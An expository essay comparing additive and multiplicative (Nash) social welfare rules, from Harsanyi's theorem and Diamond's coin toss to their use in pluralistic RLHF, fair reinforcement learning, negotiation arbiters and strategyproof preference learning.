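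A defender can also accept the priority for people near zero. If zero represents starvation, someone at 0.001 has almost nothing, and perhaps we should help that person even if people who have plenty lose a great deal. This is plausible for large improvements but much less so for changes that the person hardly notices. The priority is easier to explain in bargaining, where someone who gains only 0.001 has little reason to agree and can stop everyone else from gaining anything. A ranking of social states gives nobody such a veto, so this explanation doesn't apply to the welfare function.

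Ng preferred adding utilities to multiplying them. One of his arguments relies on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea that people cannot perceive arbitrarily small differences in welfare. We can then use the smallest difference each person can perceive as a common unit. A barely noticeable improvement counts as 1 whoever receives it, so it can't outweigh enormous losses. But this requires comparing people's units, which the product was meant to avoid.

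### Harsanyi's theorem

Ng also relied on a theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used to argue for adding utilities. It concerns the ranking of lotteries over social states. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state its premises as follows:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory.
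2. Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society. If, in addition, somebody strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it.

It follows that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + ... + wₙUₙ + c

The weights can all be positive, and the constant c doesn't affect the ranking. For a given choice of utility scales, the weights are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

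The premises imply that the formula must be a sum. By premise 3, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good, so W depends only on the list of expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries with the lists x and y, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values in x and y, by premise 1, and W is halfway between its values at x and y, by premise 2. The same reasoning works for any other probability, so W changes at a constant rate along every straight line between two lists. The only functions that do this are weighted sums plus a constant.

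The product of two people's utilities changes at a varying rate. Along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), it rises from 0 to 0.25 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0.

### A coin toss for one ticket

Suppose Ann and Ben both want the same concert ticket. It is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the other person gets 0.

| Option | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
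| Give it to Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The product of utilities ranks tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets a ticket above giving it to either of them for certain. This violates the independence condition of expected utility theory. Giving Ann the ticket is as good as giving it to Ben, so independence requires the two options to remain equally good when each is mixed with a 50% chance of giving it to Ben. The first mixture is the coin toss and the second gives Ben the ticket for certain, so the product should rank these equally.

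Diamond (1967) used an example of this kind against Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. The sum is the same whether we toss a coin or give Ann the ticket, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". He concluded that society's preferences need not satisfy expected utility theory, so he rejected premise 2.

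Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that Diamond's judgement conflicts not only with independence but also with a much weaker principle, known as state dominance. However the coin lands, one person gets the ticket and the other doesn't, and an impartial observer considers these two results equally good. The toss therefore can't lead to anything better than giving Ann the ticket, so anyone who agrees with Diamond has to say that a lottery can be better than all of its possible results. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (2023) likewise takes Diamond's view to require violating state dominance.

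The rule also causes a problem after the coin has landed. If Ann wins, giving her the ticket yields utilities of (1, 0), whose product is 0, while tossing again would yield a product of 0.25. Someone who reapplied the rule after each toss would therefore never hand over the ticket. To avoid this, they would have to apply the rule to the whole plan in advance and then stick to it.

### Geometric rationality

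Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, defends such plans in a series of essays on geometric rationality. *unpacking geometric rationality*, published in December 2025, rebuilds his idea of a geometrically rational agent in simpler steps. Such an agent combines utility functions by taking their geometric mean. When the functions have equal weight, this gives the same ranking as their product.

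Garrabrant's main example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. The following numbers fit his story:

| Place | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If Alice and Bob have to choose between Atlanta and Boston, Boston gives the larger product of utilities. But suppose Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, and they will move there if he does. Their expected utilities are (2.2, 8.2) if Atlanta is their second choice, with a product of 18.04, and (2, 8.4) if Boston is, with a product of 16.8. Maximizing the product now means choosing Atlanta as the second choice. The independence axiom forbids this switch, because both plans include the same 80% chance of California. Garrabrant considers the switch fair, because Bob does so well in most of the possible futures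 that Alice should have her way in the rest.

Critics usually argue that such preferences let others exploit the couple. If the job falls through and Alice and Bob then consider only the remaining options, they will prefer Boston and pay a small sum to switch to a plan they could have had for free. Garrabrant answers that they should move to Atlanta as planned instead of paying, because their plan was fair across all the futures that were possible when they made it. This prevents the exploitation, but Bob has to give up Boston to make up for a success he never had.

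### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that social decisions should meet the same standards of rationality as individual ones. Sen objected that this assumes what is in dispute, since Diamond's example is a reason to doubt that those standards apply to social decisions.

Harsanyi's more interesting reply, which Mongin and Pivato also describe, is that a "great lottery of life" had already determined who would be Ann and who would be Ben. If we include that lottery, each had an equal chance of being the person who gets the ticket. Giving it to Ann is therefore fair, and another coin toss would not make it fairer.

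Harsanyi and Garrabrant both count past chances, but Harsanyi goes much further back. If Bob's lost chance of a job in California matters, one can ask why his chances at birth don't. There is no reason to toss a coin for the ticket if all past chances count, but if none do, there is a reason to keep tossing it, because earlier tosses don't count either. So a defender of the coin toss needs a principled point from which to start counting chances, perhaps when Ann and Ben both acquired a claim to the ticket.

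Harsanyi's lottery is also open to doubt because nobody ever faced it. Ben, for example, was never a person without an identity who might have become Ann. Mongin and Pivato cite work by Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that the probability of being a particular person need not follow the same rules as the probability of an event.

Another way to defend the sum is to count fairness as part of the outcome. Suppose having had a fair chance is worth 0.1 to the loser. Then the utilities after the toss add up to 1.1, compared with 1 if we give Ann the ticket. The sum now favours the toss without violating any of Harsanyi's premises. However, utilities then depend on how the ticket was allocated as well as on who has it.

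### Taking logarithms before or after averaging

There are two ways to extend the product to lotteries. One can first work out each person's expected utility and then take logarithms, or take logarithms for each possible result and then work out the expected value. If E stands for the expected value, the two formulas are

ln E[u₁] + ... + ln E[uₙ]

E[ln u₁ + ... + ln uₙ]

The two agree when there is no risk. The first is the logarithm of the product used for the coin toss. The second is an expected value, so it satisfies premise 2, but it can violate premise 3.

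Mongin and Pivato give an example of the violation. Under one plan, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 9 and which gets 81. Under another, it decides who gets 25 and who gets 64. Both people prefer the first plan, which gives each an expected utility of 45, compared with 44.5 under the second. But 25 × 64 is 1,600 and 9 × 81 is 729, so the expected logarithm is higher under the second plan.

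Adding up the logarithms of people's expected utilities respects any preference they all share, but it can favour gambles that are certain to leave someone with zero utility. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compared utilities of (3, 1) for certain with a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The toss gives both people an expected utility of 2, so the product of their expected utilities is 4, compared with 3 for the certain option.

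| Rule | (3, 1) or a toss for 4 | 9 and 81, or 25 and 64 | Premise violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | Equally good | 9 and 81 | None |
| Logarithms of expected utilities | The toss | 9 and 81 | Society follows expected utility theory |
| Expected logarithms | (3, 1) | 25 and 64 | Society respects unanimous preferences |

People who favor the product because it protects the worst-off have reason to maximize the expected sum of the logarithms of utilities, though this sometimes means overruling a preference that everyone shares. If the aim is instead to find terms everyone could accept in advance, it makes more sense to maximize the sum of the logarithms of expected utilities.

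### Utilities and welfare

Harsanyi's theorem shows how society must combine the utilities that describe people's choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) discusses the objection that these utilities may not measure how well off people are. Sen made this objection in the 1970s, and the philosopher John Broome called it the standard objection. The cube or the exponential of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility represents the same preferences, although its expected value generally does not. Harsanyi's premises don't determine which of these numbers measures welfare.

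If the objection is right, Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with multiplying people's welfare. Suppose everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the logarithm of their welfare. A person is then indifferent between a welfare of 10 for certain and an even chance of 1 or 100. Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities becomes a weighted sum of logarithms of welfare, which ranks states by a weighted product of welfare when there is no risk. The theorem excludes the Bernoulli-Nash function only if the numbers we multiply are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Mongin and Pivato think critics have shown that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility might differ from welfare, but not that it does.

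The theorem also requires people to agree on the probabilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that the corresponding premises in Savage's theory contradict each other when two people have different beliefs and different utilities but agree about at least one pair of options. In such cases, anyone who cites Harsanyi's premises against the product also has to give up one of them. Sprumont's version of the product, which uses each person's own probabilities, gives up the second premise.

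### Relative utilitarianism

Scale invariance alone doesn't require multiplying utilities. Relative utilitarianism, which adds up utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is also scale-invariant, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. The main change allows the social ranking of two options to depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other.

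Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference with gambles. Suppose Ann considers option X as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of her best outcome and a 20% chance of her worst, and option Y as good as the same gamble with a 30% chance of her best outcome and a 70% chance of her worst. Her strength of preference for X over Y is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Karni and Weymark add to Harsanyi's conditions that if Ben prefers Y to X exactly as strongly and nobody else has a preference, X and Y are equally good for society. In Harsanyi's formula, moving from Y to X changes W by 0.5 times Ann's weight minus 0.5 times Ben's. Since X and Y are equally good for society, this change must be zero, so Ann and Ben have equal weights. The same argument applies to every pair of people.

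Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this measure of strength expresses a moral judgement. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't.

Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, gave a different argument, which applies the Pareto condition to groups as well as to individuals. However, Karni and Weymark report that Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo later found a counterexample to a result that Dhillon's 1998 derivation relies on, and that it is not known whether the derivation is correct.

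Relative utilitarianism and maximizing the product can lead to different choices. Suppose Ann and Ben add a joint plan worth (9, 1) to Ann's plan at (10, 0) and Ben's at (0, 4). After rescaling, the joint plan is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.25 to Ben. The total is 1.15, compared with 1 for each of the other plans, so relative utilitarianism selects the joint plan. If utilities are measured from no deal, the product is largest for a lottery worth (6, 2), which gives a 2/3 chance of the joint plan and a 1/3 chance of Ben's. Relative utilitarianism never ranks a lottery above the best of its possible results.

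Dhillon points out that the Nash solution and relative utilitarianism deal with arbitrary utility scales in opposite ways. The Nash solution removes each person's zero point by subtraction, and a change of unit only multiplies every product by the same factor. Under relative utilitarianism, a change of zero point would add the same amount to every total, and the weights adjust to cancel any change of unit.

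| Rule | Information needed besides preferences between gambles |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | A common unit of utility |
| Maximin | Comparable levels of utility |
| Bernoulli-Nash function | A zero point for each person |
| Relative utilitarianism | The set of outcomes that determines each person's best and worst |

The last two rules need less evidence about people's welfare, but someone has to justify the zero points or the set of outcomes. Relative utilitarianism depends on the best outcome as well as the worst, which caused the reversal in Sprumont's example of the two research policies.

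### Which compromises people choose

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgements are closer to the sum or to the product. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department had to choose among three proposals, each of which affected three groups of equal size. The proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or the cost of medical visits, or added years of life. In one case, the proposals lowered the average cost of a visit by these amounts in dollars:

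| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Participants chose the proposal they considered the best compromise. Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart whose areas represented the sum, a chart whose volumes represented the product, or both charts. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants, who gave 216 responses to cases where the two rules disagreed.

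Without charts, 54% of the responses matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum, depending on which charts participants saw. Random guessing would match each rule 33% of the time. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants chose it in only 42% of responses without charts, compared with at least 64% with charts.

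In the example above, participants might have chosen the third proposal just because it treats the groups equally. Moore and colleagues therefore also compared the product with maximin and with a formula that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. When the product and one of these rules gave different results, participants favoured the product's result, however large the penalty was. This makes a simple preference for equality a less likely explanation.

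But the results support the product only if utility is measured from a zero at which a group gets no benefit. Suppose an earlier reform had saved each group 100 dollars per visit, and we counted the savings from both reforms. The product would then be about 4.08 million for the second proposal and 3.44 million for the third, so it would favour the same proposal as the sum. The experiment gave every group a benefit of at least 1 and involved no lotteries, so it didn't test how people react to zero utilities, losses or Diamond's coin toss.

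Adding and multiplying utilities often give the same answer. When Moore and colleagues generated cases with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, the two methods gave different answers in 162 of 19,657 (0.8%). When benefits could fall anywhere from 1 to 101, they differed in 17% of cases. They differed in 0.7% of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars.

Moore and colleagues gave the same cases to several language models, the most capable being a June 2023 version of GPT-4. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the proposal favoured by the product even more often than people did. But its apparent preference for the product may have had some other cause, because in the main set of cases where both rules favoured the same proposal, it chose that proposal significantly more often than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. With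 benefits from the wider range, it did better than chance in every condition. Smaller models came closer to random guessing.

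## AI systems that must serve several groups

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, the developers fit a reward function that gives higher numbers to the responses people tend to choose, and the model learns to produce responses with high rewards. Developers usually fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons, so if groups of users want different things, the function mixes their preferences in proportions that nobody deliberately chose.

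An alternative treats the groups as parties with conflicting interests:

1. Record which group each comparison comes from, and fit a separate reward function for each group.
2. Fix a zero for each group's reward.
3. For every available policy, meaning a rule for how the system responds to requests, work out each group's expected reward above its zero.
4. Choose the policy with the largest product of these rewards.

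### One reward function or several

The fitting usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose one response over another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. This probability is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1 and 95% when d is 3.

Suppose an assistant must use a single style for all its answers about health, and two groups of users have these rewards:

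| Style | First group | Second group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Detailed | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first group supplies 70% of the comparisons. It chooses the brief style over the medium one 95% of the time, and the second group does so 12% of the time, so brief wins 70% of the pooled comparisons with medium. Brief also wins 71% of the pooled comparisons with detailed. A single reward function fitted to the pooled comparisons therefore ranks brief first, which gives the second group its worst style. Medium has the largest Nash product of any style, and no random mixture of styles has a larger one.

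If the second group supplied 70% of the comparisons instead, the pooled reward would be highest for the detailed option. The product would still be highest for the medium option, because the number of comparisons a group supplies affects how accurately we know its reward but not the group's weight in the product.

Pooling doesn't reliably maximize the sum of utilities, so it can fail even by the standards of a utilitarian who might not mind the majority winning. If the second group makes up 70% of users as well as 70% of the feedback, the average reward is 2.3 for medium and 2.1 for detailed, yet the pooled comparisons favour detailed. The comparisons record how often people prefer a response, which is an imperfect guide to how much better it is for them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) discusses this gap between comparisons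 and average utility. Researchers measure it by "distortion", the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of what the system learns.

### How much feedback separate rewards need

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analysed how many comparisons are enough to find a policy with nearly the largest product. In their model, a response has d numerical features, and a party's reward is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Learning d weights separately for every party would take a lot of data, so they assumed that each party's weights combine the same r patterns, with r much smaller than d. The patterns can then be learned from everyone's comparisons, and a party's own comparisons are needed only to learn how it combines them.

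Because the estimates remain uncertain, the method pessimistically scores each policy by the lowest product that is still plausible given the data, then picks the policy with the highest score. This prevents a policy from being chosen just because there are too few comparisons to show how bad it is.

With M parties and n comparisons from each, the chosen policy's geometric mean of rewards falls short of the best possible by at most a constant multiple of

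C × √((r² + d·r²·ln d/M + ln(M/δ))/n)

except with probability δ. The factor C is large if, for any one party, the comparisons say little about the kinds of response that the best policy would give. Extensive feedback from most groups therefore doesn't make up for thin feedback from one.

Because of the square root, halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons from every party. Sharing patterns saves data only if there are many parties. With 1,000 features, three patterns and δ at 5%, the expression in the inner brackets is about 81 for 1,000 parties and over 6,000 for ten. The corresponding figure for learning each party's reward separately is about 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The bound is the same for the sum and for maximin, so the product doesn't require more feedback than either of them.

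Zhong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The method came closer to the best product than separate learning or pooling at every sample size from 150 to 3,000. Pooling stayed well short of the best product even with the most data, and giving each party equal total weight in the pool didn't fix this. The simulation follows the theory's assumptions, so it doesn't show whether real groups share a few patterns.

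If a group usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function fits its preferences, so there are no utilities to multiply. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues use a method largely unrelated to the Nash solution. They average the parties' preferences for each pair of responses and look for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average.

### The missing zero

If we add 5 to all of a group's rewards, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the choices that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. More comparisons therefore can't tell us where a group's zero should be. Zhong and colleagues add one fixed constant to every party's reward and acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different best policy. The health assistant shows how:

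| Constant added to all rewards | Product for brief | Product for medium | Product for detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 55 | 56 | 40 |
| 10 | 160 | 156 | 130 |

Medium is best if the constant is below 6, and brief is best if it is above 6. The comparisons are the same in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues also have a mathematical reason to use a large constant, because they need every policy to have a positive value for every party. Their constant exceeds the largest reward, in magnitude, that the model allows. This puts the zero below anything a party could experience, so the product behaves more like the sum, as it does when social states are ranked from a distant zero.

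A fixed constant also removes scale invariance. Suppose the constant is 10 and the second group's learned rewards double, from 0, 2 and 3 to 0, 4 and 6. The product for medium rises to 182 while brief stays at 160, so medium replaces brief as the best style. The doubling doesn't cancel out because it applies to the rewards but not to the constant. This matters because the Bradley-Terry unit reflects how consistently people choose, so a group with firm opinions gets larger learned rewards than one whose members often hesitate, even if both have the same amount at stake.

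One solution is to subtract each group's reward for a fallback response, such as a refusal to answer, from its reward for any other response. Comparisons can reveal this difference, and a change of unit then multiplies all of the group's gains by the same factor, so scale invariance returns. But the choice of fallback must be justified, just as the choice of a disagreement point must be. If the fallback is an existing assistant that gives brief answers, any other style makes the first group worse off, so the rule keeps the brief style and leaves the second group with its worst outcome. A refusal might be a fairer starting point, though some groups mind refusals much more than others.

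### Rewards that accumulate

Many systems make a long series of decisions, and each person cares about their total benefit. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. Suppose Ann's favourite would add 2 to her total and nothing to Ben's, while Ben's favourite would add 1 to his and nothing to hers.

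| Totals so far (Ann, Ben) | Product after buying Ann's favourite | Product after buying Ben's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| (1, 3) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The shop and the desserts are the same in both rows, but the best choice depends on who did well in earlier weeks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, past rewards add the same amount to the total of every option, so an agent can ignore them and choose the best action for the current situation. Standard algorithms rely on this property to break a long problem into single steps. Taking logarithms doesn't restore this property, because the logarithm of a total isn't the sum of the logarithms of its parts.

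Fan and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps a running total for each person. At every step it estimates what each action would eventually bring each person, adds that to the person's total, and takes the action that gives the largest product of these sums. In two simulated environments it did better than maximizing any fixed weighted sum. However, they proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best product in general. Assigning indivisible items one at a time is a special case of their problem, so Lee's hardness result applies to it too.

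*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) multiplies people's expected totals instead of averaging the product over possible runs. This makes the problem much easier, because a computer that knows how the environment works can find the best policy efficiently. But as with lotteries, a policy can score well even though every run leaves somebody with nothing.

Mandal and Gan adapted Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms to policies and showed that only the product satisfies them. They also proved that, with n parties, the policy that maximizes the product gives everyone at least 1/n of what they would get under maximin. This follows from proportional fairness. If we divide each party's value under some other policy by its value under the product-maximizing policy, the n ratios add up to at most n, so none can exceed n.

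When the system must learn its environment by trial and error, their bounds on the welfare it loses while learning grow exponentially with the number of parties. At least part of this growth comes from measuring welfare as a product of the parties' rewards. If each party can collect up to 10, the product can reach 100 with two parties and 100,000 with five, so the same percentage shortfall is a far larger number. Zhong and colleagues measure the shortfall in the geometric mean, which stays on the scale of one party's reward. In their bound, the term d·r²·ln d/M shrinks as the number of parties, M, increases, and only the small term ln(M/δ) grows.

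### Nash welfare in language-model training

In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied Nash welfare to a language model with 4 billion parameters. They wanted to keep personalized assistants from giving some social groups fewer correct answers than others. They defined 75 groups by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and had a language model write personas to represent them. In training, the model answered the same question for eight groups at a time. It was rewarded for correctness and a suitable style, and penalized when correctness differed between groups.

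A group with total reward R contributes R plus a multiple of ln(R + ε) to the training objective. The objective therefore combines the utilitarian sum with Nash welfare. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a version without the logarithm to test its effect. In the table, StereoSet tests for social stereotypes and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge.

| Test | Version | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
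|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Original model | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| StereoSet | Trained without the logarithm | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| StereoSet | Full method | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Original model | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Trained without the logarithm | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Full method | 80.5% | 80.0% |

As expected, the worst-served group gained most from the logarithm, but average accuracy rose too. The method didn't always even out the results. When prompts for MMLU-Pro stated the style the user wanted, the worst group was 7.4 points below the average, a larger gap than under any of the six alternative methods, although the worst group's accuracy and the average were both higher than under those methods, in some cases only slightly. The results come from one small model and are averages of two training runs, and the personas may not behave like real users.

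Correct answers have a more natural zero than learned preferences do, since a group can get none right. But the constant ε, which keeps the logarithm defined when R is 0, shifts that zero and so also determines how much priority a group with no correct answers gets. Raising R from 0 to 1 adds 6.9 to the logarithm if ε is 0.001, but only 2.4 if ε is 0.1.

The product can also balance a model's objectives, such as accuracy and brevity, during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version for language models. At each training step, every objective has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model would improve that objective fastest. The algorithm combines the gradients, choosing weights so that each weight times the resulting improvement in its objective is about 1. Meeting this condition maximizes the product of improvements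 for a step of a given size. Objectives that are improving slowly get larger weights, and multiplying one objective's reward by 10 doesn't change the direction of the step. Improvements are measured from the model as it was before the step, a zero point that is clearly defined but moves every time the model changes.

Nash learning from human feedback is a different technique, named after the Nash equilibrium. It is used to find a policy that does well in a game between two policies, and it doesn't multiply anyone's gains.

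### Comparing rules on loans and infant health

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) applies bargaining rules to decisions about individual people. Its framework predicts the result of each possible action, estimates how much each stakeholder would value it, and picks an action by a chosen rule. The paper compares systems that use the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, maximin, proportional fairness or another compromise rule with systems that pursue a single aim.

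One test used records from Lending Club, an online lender. The system could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the stakeholders were the bank, the applicant and a regulator. The other used data from a trial of home visits for infants, with a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent as stakeholders. In the lending test, the single-aim systems tended to predict more accurately but did worse on measures such as equal treatment of demographic groups. More training data or a better predictor raised accuracy and profit without clearly changing how the compromise rules compared.

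This is better evidence for considering several stakeholders than for the Nash solution in particular. Vineis and colleagues wrote the stakeholders' rewards themselves and added random noise, so no bank or parent took part. Their framework chooses between the rules by rescaling each performance measure from 0 to 1 and adding the scores with weights set by the user, so those weights determine whether Nash's rule is chosen. The rescaling also depends on the best and worst rules compared, so adding a very poor rule can change which rule is chosen, much as adding an outcome can under relative utilitarianism.

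### A simulated negotiation about fairness

Stakeholders can also bargain over a system's settings rather than its individual decisions. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) simulated 150 rounds of negotiation among 20 stakeholders over how large a disparity between groups to allow, how heavily to weigh harm, and how much accuracy to give up. A hybrid procedure that narrowed the options using medians before applying Nash bargaining achieved a welfare score of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. The hybrid procedure reached agreement in every round, while a procedure that required unanimity never did.

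The welfare score is the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction with the agreement. Nash bargaining is meant to maximize the product, not the sum, so a low score isn't a failure by its own standard. Someone who accepts the product as the right measure would want to see the products compared. A simulation like this can show whether a procedure tends to get stuck and how it performs for the preferences the researchers programmed in, but not whether real stakeholders have such preferences or whether the people affected by the system would be better off. *Bargaining Over Bias* itself distinguishes stakeholders' satisfaction with the agreement from later effects on demographic groups.

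### Learning from flawed negotiations

A system that learns to negotiate by imitating people will also copy their mistakes. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, point out that people fixate on first offers and accept early deals when better ones are available. The researchers try to recover the Nash solution from records of such negotiations.

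It uses a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and gradually removes noise until they resemble the training data. Here the numbers are the two parties' utilities. During the last part, a correction pushes the utilities towards a larger sum of the logarithms of the gains, and away from any result that leaves a party below its disagreement utility.

| Data | Nash efficiency |
|---|---|
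| 25,000 artificial negotiations | 99.45% |
| CaSiNo: people dividing food, water and firewood for camping | 54.24% |
| Deal or No Deal: people dividing books, hats and balls | 88.67% |

The method raised Nash efficiency, which measures how close the results come to the Nash solution, by 20 to 60 percentage points over generative models without the correction. Both parties always got at least their disagreement utility. But Singh and colleagues chose the best settings for each dataset using the same test data they report results on, so the figures are probably too favourable. All the experiments involved two parties.

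The correction also assumes that the possible utilities lie within a quarter circle, but a handful of books, hats and balls allows only certain combinations, so a generated pair of utilities may not correspond to any way of dividing the items. Treating people's departures from the Nash solution as bias assumes that the Nash solution was the right target. Some of the negotiators may have cared about equality, like the participants in Paris and Tokyo who gave up money for it.

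### Defining the groups

Every method that multiplies the groups' rewards needs a list of groups. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their equal weights as given, and describe equal weighting as a normative choice. For the health assistant with a constant of 5, medium beats brief 56 to 55. If the developers split the first group into two parties with identical interests, its reward enters the product twice, and brief wins 605 to 448. A group could therefore gain influence by persuading the developers that it is two groups.

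Merging groups causes the opposite problem. If the second group combines older users with users who have a chronic illness, and the older users supply most of its comparisons, the group's reward mostly reflects what the older users want. The pooling problem then recurs within the group. Smaller groups reduce it but leave fewer comparisons for learning each reward.

Groups may also disagree about the rule for combining several objectives. *Projection Optimization* (2025) lets each group choose its own weights and an exponent like the one in the power mean, and has each group set a target. One version of the method then searches for a policy whose results come as close as possible to meeting every group's target.

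An assistant that knows which group a user belongs to doesn't always need to compromise, because it can give brief answers to one group and detailed answers to the other. Brodkey and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses a single comparison from each user to learn one policy that gives different groups different responses. The groups may overlap, so a user can count as both old and chronically ill. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Their guarantee is strongest when the members of a group share a favourite response. But personalization doesn't work for questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether a public chatbot should help users write political advertisements.

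### An arbiter for purchasing agents

The missing zero is less of a problem when the parties bargain over a price. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration system in which AI agents look for products for consumers, and an arbiter made of ordinary program code sets the prices. A buyer gives the arbiter a private spending limit, and each seller submits a minimum price in a sealed bid.

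In one example, a travel package has a catalogue price of 1,050 dollars, the seller will accept no less than 910 dollars, and the buyer will pay no more than 1,000. Without a deal, the seller keeps a package worth 910 dollars and the buyer keeps the 1,000 dollars they were willing to spend, so at price x the gains are x − 910 and 1,000 − x. Their product is largest at 955 dollars, halfway between the limits, where each side gains 45 dollars. If the buyer's limit were 900 dollars, the arbiter would report that no agreement is possible. If the catalogue price were below the buyer's limit, the formula would use the catalogue price instead.

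The language models never choose these numbers, partly because they might be too accommodating to each other. But the rule gives the people behind them a reason to misstate their limits. A buyer who reports a ceiling of 960 instead of 1,000 pays 935 dollars and saves 20. A seller who reports a floor of 950 raises the price to 975. If the buyer reports 940 and the seller 970, the deal fails even though it would have created 90 dollars of gains.

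Cognizant acknowledges that the arbiter doesn't guarantee truthful bids and that prices can reveal private information. A buyer with a ceiling of 1,000 who sees a price of 955 can work out that the seller's floor was 910, and could use this in the next negotiation. The formula also includes only price, although a traveller might care more about being able to cancel.

### Misreporting preferences

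Groups that train an AI system with comparisons can exaggerate too. In the health assistant with a constant of 10, the second group's rewards doubled when its members chose more consistently, and the best style changed from brief to medium. The second group prefers medium to brief, so its members benefit from pretending to be more certain than they are, for example by choosing medium over brief 98% of the time instead of 88%. Scale invariance would make this exaggeration useless, but the fixed constant removes scale invariance.

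Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that Zhong and colleagues' method can be manipulated. In their worst case, one dishonest person can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad, even if everyone else is honest and there is plenty of data. This person disagrees with the others and claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The learned policy then gives up what people want in order to provide that feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues judged the policy by average reward, not by the product, but a policy that gives almost nothing to anyone is bad by both standards.

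Removing all incentives to lie can greatly reduce the average reward. With k people, any method under which honesty is always the best strategy achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which leaves only two kinds of rule for such cases. The first kind always follows the same person, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants. The second always chooses between the same two options, which may both be nearly worthless.

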